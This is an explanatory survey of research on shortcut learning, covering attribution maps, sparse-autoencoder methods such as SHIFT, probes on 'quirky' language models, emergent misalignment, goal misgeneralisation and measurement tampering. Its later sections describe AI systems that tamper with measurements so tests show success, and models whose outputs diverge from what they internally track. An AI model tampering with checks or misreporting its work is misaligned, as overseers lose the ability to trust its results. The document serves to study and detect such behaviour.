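Testing cues one at a time can understate a model's dependence on them. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset for studying models that have two shortcuts available. The task is to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country vehicles, such as trucks. Each picture has a city or country background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the vehicle in 95% of the training images, independently of each other, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of them.

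The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a model loses when one or both cues are misleading, compared with its accuracy on data like the training set.

| Training method | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO with background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO with object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
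| Group DRO with both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With ordinary training, the losses from each misleading cue alone add up to 26.5 points, but the loss is 69.2 points when both cues are misleading. When only one cue is misleading, the other still matches the vehicle and can support the right answer. A developer who edited only the background would conclude that the model mostly recognised the vehicle.

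Correcting for one shortcut also increased reliance on the other. When group DRO had labels only for the background, the loss from a misleading object rose from 11.2 to 26.9 points. The model still did better than an ordinarily trained one when both cues were misleading. But a developer who repeated only the background test would have seen the improvement and missed the increased reliance on the object.

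Methods that infer groups from a model's early mistakes had the same problem. After one pass through the data, the network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice reduced reliance on the background and increased reliance on the object when its first network trained for one pass, but did the opposite when that network trained for two.

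Li and colleagues' own method trains a separate final layer on each kind of edited image, plus another classifier that sets the weight of each layer. It reduced the losses to 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both. The method does not need labels for the cues in each image, but someone has to list the cues and supply an edit for each one.

### Cues that nobody suspects

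Every edit test depends on such a list. *UNMASK* can add patterns to it, but only ones that a short piece of code can express, which excludes most differences in topic or style. For the online comments, its patterns included words for six of the eight demographic groups that human annotators had marked, but not "male" or "female".

Even a heavily studied dataset can contain a shortcut that nobody has identified. More than ten years after ImageNet's release, Li and colleagues noticed that many of its training photographs of cartons had a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, apparently from carton manufacturers. To test whether models used it, they added a similar watermark to every image in the validation set. A standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

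The watermark covered part of each object, which could explain some of that drop. But it cannot explain why accuracy on cartons rose from 48% to 88%. The watermark also raised accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 percentage points for three versions of CLIP, a family of models trained on hundreds of millions to billions of web images. Li and colleagues found similar watermarks in one of the web collections used to train CLIP models.

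ImageNet's original validation photographs of cartons have no watermark, so the network's unusually low score of 48% on them was a clue to a problem with that class. If those photographs had shared the watermark, the score would have been closer to 88%, well above the network's average, and developers would have had little reason to examine cartons.

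## Inspecting what the model computes

A developer who edits photographs to test for a shortcut has to think of the cue first. Looking inside the model might reveal a cue that nobody suspected, even when every available photograph shares it. Two networks can reach the same answer through different intermediate steps.

Suppose a network's last step combines two numbers. The first, a, is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The second, b, is 1 for a water background and −1 for land. The network answers "waterbird" when the score

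$$s = w_a a + w_b b$$

is positive. In the reduced Waterbirds collection a always equals b, so all networks whose two weights add up to 1 give identical scores for every photograph. They differ once a developer sets b to zero inside the network and computes the score again:

| Weight on bird | Weight on background | Score for a waterbird on water | Score with b set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
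| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Researchers call this kind of change an ablation. It works like a counterexample made inside the network, with the bird present and the background missing. It also distinguishes features that a network uses from those it merely computes, since the first network in the table computes b but its output doesn't depend on b. In a real network nobody has labelled a and b, so most of the work is finding them.

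### Behaviourally identical classifiers

In 2024 the interpretability researcher Samuel Marks turned this situation into a well-defined problem, discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers. It involves two classifiers, C₁ and C₂, and a task with input distribution D. On an ambiguous part of the task, D_a, the classifiers always agree:

$$C_1(x) = C_2(x) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ in } D_a.$$

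One classifier reaches its answers in the intended way and the other does not. The goal is to determine which is more accurate on all of D, using inputs from D_a and the classifiers' computations on them. The rules forbid labelled examples on which the classifiers disagree, because those would immediately show which one is more accurate.

In the hard form of the problem, the developer has no task inputs from outside D_a. In the relaxed form, the developer has some, but without labels. In the cows and camels example, only the relaxed form would include unlabelled photographs of cows on sand. Both forms allow other unlabelled data, such as the text used to pretrain a language model. DivDis uses the same data as the relaxed form but then has a person label a few of the disputed inputs, a step the rules exclude. Marks would rather see progress on the hard form, because developers may not have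 many inputs from outside D_a.

Marks is interested in the problem because of AI systems that people train by grading their answers. If the graders cannot see what is wrong with some answers, a model that does what they want will get the same grades as one that does what they approve of. Marks proposes judging such models by how they arrive at their answers, and calls this cognition-based oversight.

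### Attribution maps and SpRAy

An attribution map scores each part of an input, such as each pixel, by its effect on the model's answer. The simplest one is the size of the input gradient, which Ross and colleagues used to train models with different rules. A gradient describes only very small changes, so a method called integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image x̄ to the real image x:

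$$M_i(x) = (x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Here F is the model's score for a class, x_i is one pixel and α is the position along the path. If F multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, and the blank image is all zeros, a pixel's attribution is its weight times its brightness. Two other common methods are SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation, which drops negative signals while tracing the score back through the network.

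Each map explains a single answer, and nobody can study thousands of them, so Lapuschkin and colleagues, who described the classifier that recognised horses by a source tag, developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It makes a map for every image in a class, shrinks the maps to the same size and clusters them by similarity. A person looks at a few examples from each cluster. For the horse classifier, maps that highlight the animal would fall into different clusters from maps that highlight the corner with the tag.

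SpRAy works on ordinary images of the class, so it does not need counterexamples. The clusters are most helpful when only some of the images have the cue, as with the one-fifth of horse photographs that have a tag. If every horse photograph had the tag in the same corner, the maps might form a single cluster, and the person would have to notice the tag there. That would be fairly easy for a tag in a corner but much harder for colour, because a map shows which pixels matter but not whether they matter for their colour or their shape.

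### Planted cues and 200 participants

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people who do not know which cue to look for. They used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection, they added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if its flip rate for the cue was above 85%, and as clean if its flip rate was below 10% for every cue and class.

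To compare maps, they used a similarity index on which identical images score 1. By their own rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak visual similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity and above 0.75 high similarity. These are the results for the hospital tag on the hand X-rays:

| Attribution method | Faulty model's map vs a map of the tag alone | Clean model's map vs a map of the tag alone | Faulty vs clean model's map, images without the tag |
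|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

When an image contained the tag, the faulty models' maps highlighted it. The clean models' maps partly highlighted it too, although those models did not rely on it. On the dog photographs, the clean models' gradient maps matched the tag slightly better than the faulty models' did (0.76 versus 0.71). A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that a model used it. None of the methods worked well for the blurred background, where the faulty models' maps never scored above 0.35.

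The last column covers the case where a developer has not noticed the tag and looks only at images without it. A high score there means that a faulty model's maps look like a clean model's, so nothing would alert the developer. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps fail to reveal the fault in this situation. The scores for guided backpropagation, 0.64 to 0.75 across the three tasks, support that conclusion. The scores for the other three methods are between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity or just above it on the researchers' own scale, so the faulty and clean models' maps were rather different. Two clean models from separate training runs might differ just as much, so these scores do not prove that the maps reveal the fault, but they are weak evidence that the maps cannot.

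If every evaluation set shares the shortcut, all the images of that class have the tag, so a developer is bound to see it. The false alarms are then the bigger problem.

The study also examined testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, such as a set of X-rays with tags. TCAV finds the direction inside the network that separates these examples from others, then checks how the class score changes along that direction. It revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not on the blur. When they tested only other concepts, such as parts of the hand, they found no statistically significant difference between faulty and clean models.

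Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. When the test image had a tag, a faulty model's list contained more tagged images than a clean model's. Someone still had to choose a tagged test image and notice what the listed images had in common.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned a randomly chosen group that the model might rely on misleading cues. The table gives the median answers.

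| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No explanation led the unwarned participants to reject the faulty models, though each one lowered the median rating for a faulty model from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Training-point ranking lowered the clean model's median by the same amount, so it made people more cautious in general. Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty models.

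Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) offered a partial reply the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. To test whether explanations contain evidence of a shortcut that people overlook, they replaced the human judge with a trained classifier. For each of three planted cues (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean models to recognise simple shapes. The classifier had to tell from one explanation whether it came from a faulty or a clean model. They trained it on explanations from 140 of the 200 models and tested it on the other 60.

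With integrated-gradients maps, the classifier was 72% to 83% accurate on one set of images and at least 98% accurate on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second set, it did almost as well with images that had no cue and belonged to classes unrelated to the cue. The researchers saw nothing in the maps for those images that a person could use.

Cardozo and colleagues also showed that the earlier similarity scores are hard to interpret. In a test with artificial explanations, an ideal map scored 1.000 for similarity to the correct map, and a map of random noise scored 0.965.

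Besides a set of maps, however, their own method needs a classifier that has learned from many models trained with a known, planted cue and many trained without it. A developer with an unknown shared shortcut cannot train the second group, because all the available data contain the cue.

### Removing features with SHIFT

Attribution maps describe a model's reliance on parts of the input. A different approach breaks down what the model computes from that input. At each stage, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, its activations. A single number in the list, or neuron, rarely has a clear meaning of its own. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

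$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x).$$

Each feature has a fixed direction v_i of length 1, and f_i(x) is how active the feature is on this input. The term b is a constant, and ε(x) is the error, which is the part the features don't capture. Training penalises both this error and the total activity of the features, so most features are inactive on any given input. Many features have a recognisable meaning. For example, one might be active only on female pronouns.

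In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such features to find and remove a shared shortcut. Their method, Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), starts from an existing classifier. They built one from Pythia-70M, a very small language model from 2023, using training data from Bias in Bios that contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender and profession were completely correlated. On a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, the classifier's answers matched gender 87% of the time and profession 62% of the time, so it relied mostly on gender.

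SHIFT has to discover this without the balanced set, which the researchers used only to check the results. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's performance on the training biographies. This produced a list of 67 influential features.
2. Inspect each feature by reading the passages that activate it most and the words it makes more or less likely. The researchers judged that 55 of the 67 were irrelevant to profession, and these concerned gender.
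3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. If necessary, retrain the final layer on the same biographies, with those features still at zero.

The first step uses the same idea as setting b to zero in the bird example. If m(x) is the classifier's loss on a biography, the effect of feature i is

$$\text{effect}_i = m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x) \approx -f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}.$$

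Measuring this exactly requires running the model again for every feature. The approximation on the right needs only gradients, which the computer can calculate for many features at once. Marks and colleagues used a slower, more accurate version that averages the gradient over ten points between the feature's actual value and zero.

The table shows the results on the balanced set. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50% in the gender column.

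| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Setting the 55 features to zero raised profession accuracy to about 89%, and retraining the classifier raised it to 93%, the same as training on balanced data achieved. The retraining data still contained only male professors and female nurses, but the classifier no longer had access to most of the gender information.

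The second step matters most for detecting the shortcut, and the later steps show that its judgements were right. The researchers also tried removing the 55 features that contributed most to gender accuracy on the balanced set. Choosing features this way requires labelled counterexamples. Profession accuracy was again 88.5%, so by that measure the human judgements worked as well as the labels. The same procedure with 55 neurons reached only 75.5%. The researchers could not judge the neurons by inspection, because almost none had a clear meaning.

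This is a remarkable result for data with no counterexamples, but the conditions were favourable. The people who inspected the features already knew the shortcut was gender because they had chosen it, and Adebayo and colleagues found that people who know about a shortcut in advance may judge a model differently. The autoencoders also did not capture 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations. If a shortcut were in that part, SHIFT could detect its effect, but nobody could interpret it.

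### Features learned from other text

One could object that SHIFT doesn't solve the hard form, because it did use text in which gender and profession aren't perfectly correlated. The researchers interpreted the features with passages from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, which presumably mentions plenty of female professors and male nurses. If the interpretations depended on those passages, SHIFT would be closer to solving the relaxed form.

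Marks answers that the biographies alone would have been about as good for interpreting the features, because a person would still notice that some features are active only on female pronouns. The biographies could not rule out a feature that responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but Marks considers this hypothesis outlandish. Marks accepts that larger models and subtler behaviour could make such alternatives harder to dismiss.

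Even if people can interpret an autoencoder's features, the autoencoder first has to learn separate features for the properties they want to distinguish. Suppose two properties always occur together, each with strength 1, and their directions are at right angles. Representing them as two features gives a total activity of 2, while a single feature along the diagonal reproduces the same activations with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty on total activity therefore favours merging the two properties, and a person who inspected the merged feature could not remove one property without the other.

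This problem did not arise with the biographies because the shortcut matched the intended feature perfectly only in the classifier's training data. If a cue also accompanied the intended feature throughout the pretraining text, the two would be much harder to separate.

### Truth and what people believe

Female pronouns are also easy to recognise. Marks describes a harder case with two classifiers of factual statements. One accepts a statement if it is true, and the other accepts it if intelligent people would think it is true. The classifiers agree on every statement that people can reliably check.

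Marks expects the first step of SHIFT to mostly work here, but expects inspecting the features to fail completely. A feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to people" would be active on the same checkable statements, so the passages that activate them most would look alike, and telling the features apart would be as hard as telling the classifiers apart.

One response is to study both the text that activates each feature and how the feature interacts with others. It would be a warning sign if a feature for how clever the questioner seems affected which answer the model gave, rather than just how it worded the answer. Another response is to start with problems where the bad classifier must compute something obviously suspicious, as in measurement tampering.

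In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) ran experiments on a related problem, how to recover the correct answer from inside a model that gives a wrong one. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, to make 24 "quirky" models that judge additions as one of two characters would, depending on the name in the prompt. Alice is always right, while Bob thinks the first digit of every sum should be one higher, so he accepts 3 + 29 = 42 and rejects 3 + 29 = 32.

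They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations at one layer. The training examples were all easy sums with Alice's name in the prompt and at most two digits in the shorter number. On those examples the correct answer and the model's output nearly always agreed, so a probe could learn to predict either. The test used Bob's name and harder sums, with at least four digits in both numbers. A probe that predicted the correct answer would do well there, and one that predicted the model's output would do worse than guessing.

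The best probe was also one of the simplest. It takes the average activations for true and for false statements, and uses the difference between them as its direction:

$$w \propto \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}.$$

The probe's AUC on the test averaged 0.81. The models' own outputs had an AUC of 0.89 on hard sums with Alice's name, so the probe recovered much of what the models could do when answering truthfully. With the most varied set of prompts, the probe's AUC was only 0.74. In a later version of the paper with 12 datasets, the best probing method recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training data.

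Probes on the middle layers generally tracked the truth. Probes on later layers could do just as well on Alice's easy sums, but they often followed the model's output when Bob's name appeared. This is the shared-shortcut problem, with the model's output as the shortcut and the truth as the intended feature. A probe's accuracy on data like its training data cannot show which of the two it has learned.

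Mallen and Belrose chose the earliest layer l that was nearly as informative as the best one:

$$\text{AUC}(l) - 0.5 \ge 0.95\,(\text{AUC}_{\max} - 0.5).$$

If the best layer has an AUC of 0.97, for example, the rule picks the first layer that reaches about 0.95. A developer could apply this rule without any of Bob's examples. But the researchers proposed it after seeing that middle layers generalised better than late ones, and they could learn this only from examples where the truth and the output differed.

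They also built a detector that flags unusual internal states without identifying the right answer. It records the outputs of the probes at every layer on Alice's easy sums, then measures how far a new input's outputs are from that pattern. It separated Bob's hard sums from Alice's with an average AUC of at least 0.98 for every type of probe, and 0.95 in the later version. The detector had no examples of the untruthful behaviour to learn from.

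The quirky models are an easier case than Marks's in one respect. Their training included both correct and incorrect judgements, and a name in the prompt indicated which to give. Mallen and Belrose point out that a model might instead always use a process that doesn't track the truth, and might be wrong only on questions nobody can check. A model that always reported what people believe would be one example. Its internal states might look the same on checkable and uncheckable questions, so the detector might have nothing unusual to flag.

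### Automated and faster versions of SHIFT

Inspecting features by hand is slow, and Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. For each feature, the model received five passages that activated it and the five words it promoted most, then rated the feature's connection to concepts such as gender and profession from 0 to 4. The researchers then removed features that the model rated as unrelated to the intended concept. The model's agreement with human ratings was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, and it sometimes missed a connection.

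Karvonen and colleagues wanted to grade sparse autoencoders, so they turned the result into a score:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{before}}}.$$

The three terms are the classifier's accuracy after the removal, its accuracy before the removal, and the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. The original SHIFT experiment, without retraining, would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. A faster version of the score skips the judge and selects features with a probe trained on gender labels. Scores with and without the judge's filter were closely correlated (0.81), so the fast version is useful for comparing autoencoders. However, it requires labels for the shortcut, so it only works for shortcuts that have already been identified.

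Estimating the effects of features also takes longer as models grow. CircuitLasso, which Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoids interventions and gradients through the language model. It runs the model once on each training biography, records the features at one layer, and fits a sparse linear classifier to them:

$$\hat A = \arg\min_A\; \mathcal{L}(y, A^\top Z) + \lambda \lVert A\rVert_1.$$

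Z contains the feature activations, y contains the professions, and A contains one weight per feature. The second term pushes most weights to zero. A person then inspects the features with the largest weights and removes those that concern gender, as in SHIFT.

Yin and colleagues compared the two methods on the biographies, using Pythia-70M and two larger models from 2024. The table gives profession accuracy on the balanced set and running time, excluding retraining and human inspection.

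| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 72.8% | 77.1% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 94.2% | 96.0% |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5% | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 94.2% | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| Time for SHIFT | 258 s | 371 s | 908 s |
| Time for CircuitLasso | 37 s | 47 s | 107 s |

CircuitLasso was seven to eight times as fast and slightly more accurate. The table also shows that removing the right features does not always leave a good classifier. On Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT without retraining removed nearly all the reliance on gender, reducing gender accuracy from 79.5% to 51.6%, but profession accuracy rose by only 3.2 points. A developer judging by that small improvement would wrongly conclude that the classifier had hardly relied on gender.

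CircuitLasso is less suited than SHIFT to detecting shortcuts in an existing classifier, because it fits a new classifier to the features and its large weights show what that new classifier uses. When gender and profession are completely correlated, the two classifiers could rely on them to different degrees. SHIFT measures how features affect the existing classifier, which a developer needs to know before using it.

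### Shortcuts in fine-tuning weight changes

SHIFT and CircuitLasso both need a person or a language model to decide which features are irrelevant. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) replace that decision with assumptions about how a shortcut changes a model's weights. Their main example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, also makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They argue that the model learns a malicious persona along with the task because every training example contains both.

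Their method is gradient projection of associated spurious patterns (GRASP). It uses low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that leaves each original weight matrix alone and trains a small correction to it, ΔW. GRASP has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model in the usual way.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to split each correction into simple parts, ordered by size. Each part responds to one direction v in its input and produces one direction u in its output. Keep the directions of the largest part, on the assumption that it is the shortcut.
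3. Discard the corrections and fine-tune again from the start, removing that part from every update.

If g is the update that training would normally make to a weight matrix, the last stage replaces it with

$$g - \langle g, uv^\top\rangle\,uv^\top,$$

where the angle brackets measure how much of g lies along the suspected part. The original model keeps whatever it already had in that direction, and fine-tuning cannot add to it. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), a method from 2025, instead erases chosen directions from the model's activations during fine-tuning, and needs labels for the concept it removes.

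The second stage finds the shortcut only under certain conditions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues first assume that each example's gradient is the sum of a shortcut part and a task part. They then make three further assumptions:

- Coherence: the shortcut pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, and only the strength of the push varies.
- Task complexity: the task's push is spread over many directions, because the task has many different parts. Insecure code, for instance, includes several unrelated kinds of vulnerability.
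- Surprise: the shortcut's average push is much stronger than the task's, because the pretrained model did not expect the two to go together.

From these they prove a lower bound on how well the largest part matches the shortcut. They measure the match by multiplying the overlap between the two output directions by the overlap between the two input directions, so a perfect match would be 1:

$$\text{match} \ge 1 - \frac{2R}{\sqrt{r}} - \text{noise}.$$

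Here R is the strength of the task's average push divided by that of the shortcut's, and r is the number of directions the task is spread over. The last term, the noise term, is larger when the task's push varies more between examples. It is the only term that shrinks with more data, in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples. If the task's push is a fifth as strong as the shortcut's and covers 16 directions, the middle term is 0.1, so with enough data the match is at least about 0.9. If the two are equally strong and the task covers four directions, the middle term is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

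Nothing in the proof requires counterexamples, so it covers a shortcut that appears in every training example. The researchers tested GRASP on three fine-tuning tasks and measured the side effects with questions on other subjects:

| Fine-tuning data | Side effect | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (32-billion-parameter model) | Misaligned answers | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Bad medical advice (1.5-billion-parameter model) | Misaligned answers | 2.7% | 0.5% |
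| Right-leaning posts about personal finance (1.5-billion-parameter model) | Increase in the probability of right-leaning answers | 13.7 points | 6.1 points |

The percentages for misaligned answers leave out incoherent ones. With those included, the rate was 59.1% after ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code and still zero with GRASP. GRASP also kept most of what the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. With it, the coding model wrote vulnerable code in 92.3% of test cases, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 39.9% before any fine-tuning. The two CAFT variants tested left more misaligned answers, 0.5% and 2.4%, and scored lower on the coding task. For the financial posts, the model's advice scored 0.99 out of 5 for substance with GRASP and 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning, down from 1.69 before any fine-tuning.

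Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose these three datasets because the assumptions plausibly held for them. In each case, the largest part of the weight change stood out clearly from the rest, as the theory predicts for a single coherent shortcut. A simple task could also produce such a gap, so the gap does not show that the largest part is the shortcut. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that someone who knows the subject inspect the largest part before deciding to remove it.

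Many tasks in shortcut research are much narrower than writing code or giving financial advice. Telling waterbirds from landbirds involves only two classes, and learning to do it might change the weights mainly in one direction. If the bird influenced that change more than the background did, GRASP would remove the bird's influence and leave the model relying on the background.

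## AI misbehaviour that evaluations cannot show

An AI system that takes actions, called an agent, can have the same problem as a classifier that relies on the background. If two goals lead to the same actions in every test, test scores cannot show which one the agent has learned.

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries out actions in an environment, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that led to a reward. Researchers call the resulting rule for choosing actions a policy. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, describe the problem with two rewards, R, which the developers intended, and R′, which they did not:

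$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}}, \qquad \pi|_{\mathcal{E}'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'}.$$

Here π is the agent's policy and π^R is a policy that maximises R. The bar restricts a policy to a set of environments, 𝓔 for the training environments and 𝓔′ for new ones. In training, the agent's behaviour fits both R and R′, but in the new environments it fits only R′. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent is still skilful but pursues the wrong goal, so it can do more harm than one that stops working.

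### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing whether agents can play levels they have not seen before. The character starts at the far left of each level, has to get past monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward only by collecting a coin at the far right. A program can generate as many new test levels as needed, but it always puts the coin at the far right, so an agent that has learned to go right gets the same reward as one that has learned to get the coin.

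In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still got past the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. When they did this in just 2% of levels, the agents missed the coin much less often, and raising the percentage helped further. Varied examples were less effective in a second game, where the agent had to find a piece of cheese in a maze. If the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent went to that corner even after the researchers moved the cheese. If the cheese was placed at random within a region around the corner during training, the agent still relied on the location unless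 the region was quite large.

Armstrong and colleagues repeated the coin experiment. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, but an untrained baseline that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. They think the agent probably did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their agents with how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agents got the coin more often than that, so the coin may have had some effect on their behaviour.

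The coin in the training levels was always next to a wall, so the agent could have learned the unintended goal "go to the wall" instead of "go right". Langosco and colleagues tested this by building an end wall that the character could pass through. The agent reached it 114 times and kept going right every time. Its network also contains a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. This estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to it. A developer who looked only at the critic would have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall.

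Armstrong and colleagues then used a form of disagreement training called Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). ACE took images from 50 new levels, without reward information, and produced two candidate rewards, one that matched going right and one that matched getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one typical image for each. With the right choice and further training in the new environments, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Without a choice, an agent that maximised the average of the two candidates got it in 65.42%.

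Some of that gain may come from practice on levels with moved coins, which the standard agent never saw in training. Like other forms of disagreement training, the method also needs inputs on which the candidates differ.

### Other unintended goals

Training can leave the intended goal undefined. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line. When they then put it in a maze with a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. If the developers wanted it to seek lines, it had learned the wrong goal, but nothing in its training indicated that shape mattered more than colour.

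Goal misgeneralisation can also happen without reinforcement learning. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked arithmetic examples. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the examples showed the model asking for their values before giving the answer. All ten examples fit both a rule of asking for whatever is unknown and a rule of always asking something first. When asked for 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before it answered.

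A short test can hide the difference between two goals. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a game where it earned reward for collecting apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. The training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. The researchers then tested the agent in games of 200 steps. Trained agents often destroyed all the monsters early in these longer games, but this one kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained in games of 100 steps did not have this problem. If the test games had also lasted 25 steps, the researchers would have seen nothing wrong.

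Another of their examples shows why a capable agent can do worse than a broken one. An agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a bot that knew the order. It got stuck when the researchers turned the agent's view upside down. When they instead replaced the bot with one that took a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and kept losing reward.

### Measurement tampering

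In CoinRun the reward itself was correct. Developers have a further problem when they cannot observe an outcome directly and have to rely on measurements of it, such as whether a program passes a set of tests. In measurement tampering, an AI system manipulates the measurements so that they indicate a good outcome that has not happened. Good measurements and good outcomes coincide in the data that people understand well enough to check, so the measurements are a shared shortcut and the outcome is the intended feature.

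*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for studying the problem. Each has a trusted set, in which the measurements always match the outcome, and an untrusted set, in which they sometimes do not. All the measurements are good in both "real positives" and "fake positives", but the outcome is good only in real positives. The task is to tell the two apart without outcome labels for the untrusted set.

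In one dataset, each example is a short computer program that starts with a diamond in a vault. A protector and a robber then change the vault's contents. Three measurements check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In a fake positive, all three measurements are good although the diamond is gone. In one such program, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and other code has already rigged the other two checks. The training data contained 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted programs. Of the untrusted programs, 40% were real positives and 10% were fake, so one in five of those with three good measurements was fake.

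| Dataset | Outcome to detect | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | The diamond is still in the vault | Shine, hardness and printed description | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories | An AI in a story really reaches its profit target | An auditor's three checks | Three methods beat the baselines |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three features of an edited version | Two methods beat the baselines |
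| Function correctness | A program always works | Its test results | The baselines did best |

One simple baseline is to train a probe on the trusted data in the hope that it learns the outcome, not the measurements. On the stories, these probes had an AUC well below 0.5, so they tended to rate fake positives above real ones.

The best method on the stories and the text properties looks for failed tampering. If some measurements are good and others bad, something may have interfered with them. The method trains a probe to distinguish these mixed examples from trusted ones, then applies it to examples whose measurements are all good. Another method, probing after concept erasure (PACE), tries to remove the shortcut from the network's activations z:

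$$z' = z - \langle z, \hat d\rangle\,\hat d.$$

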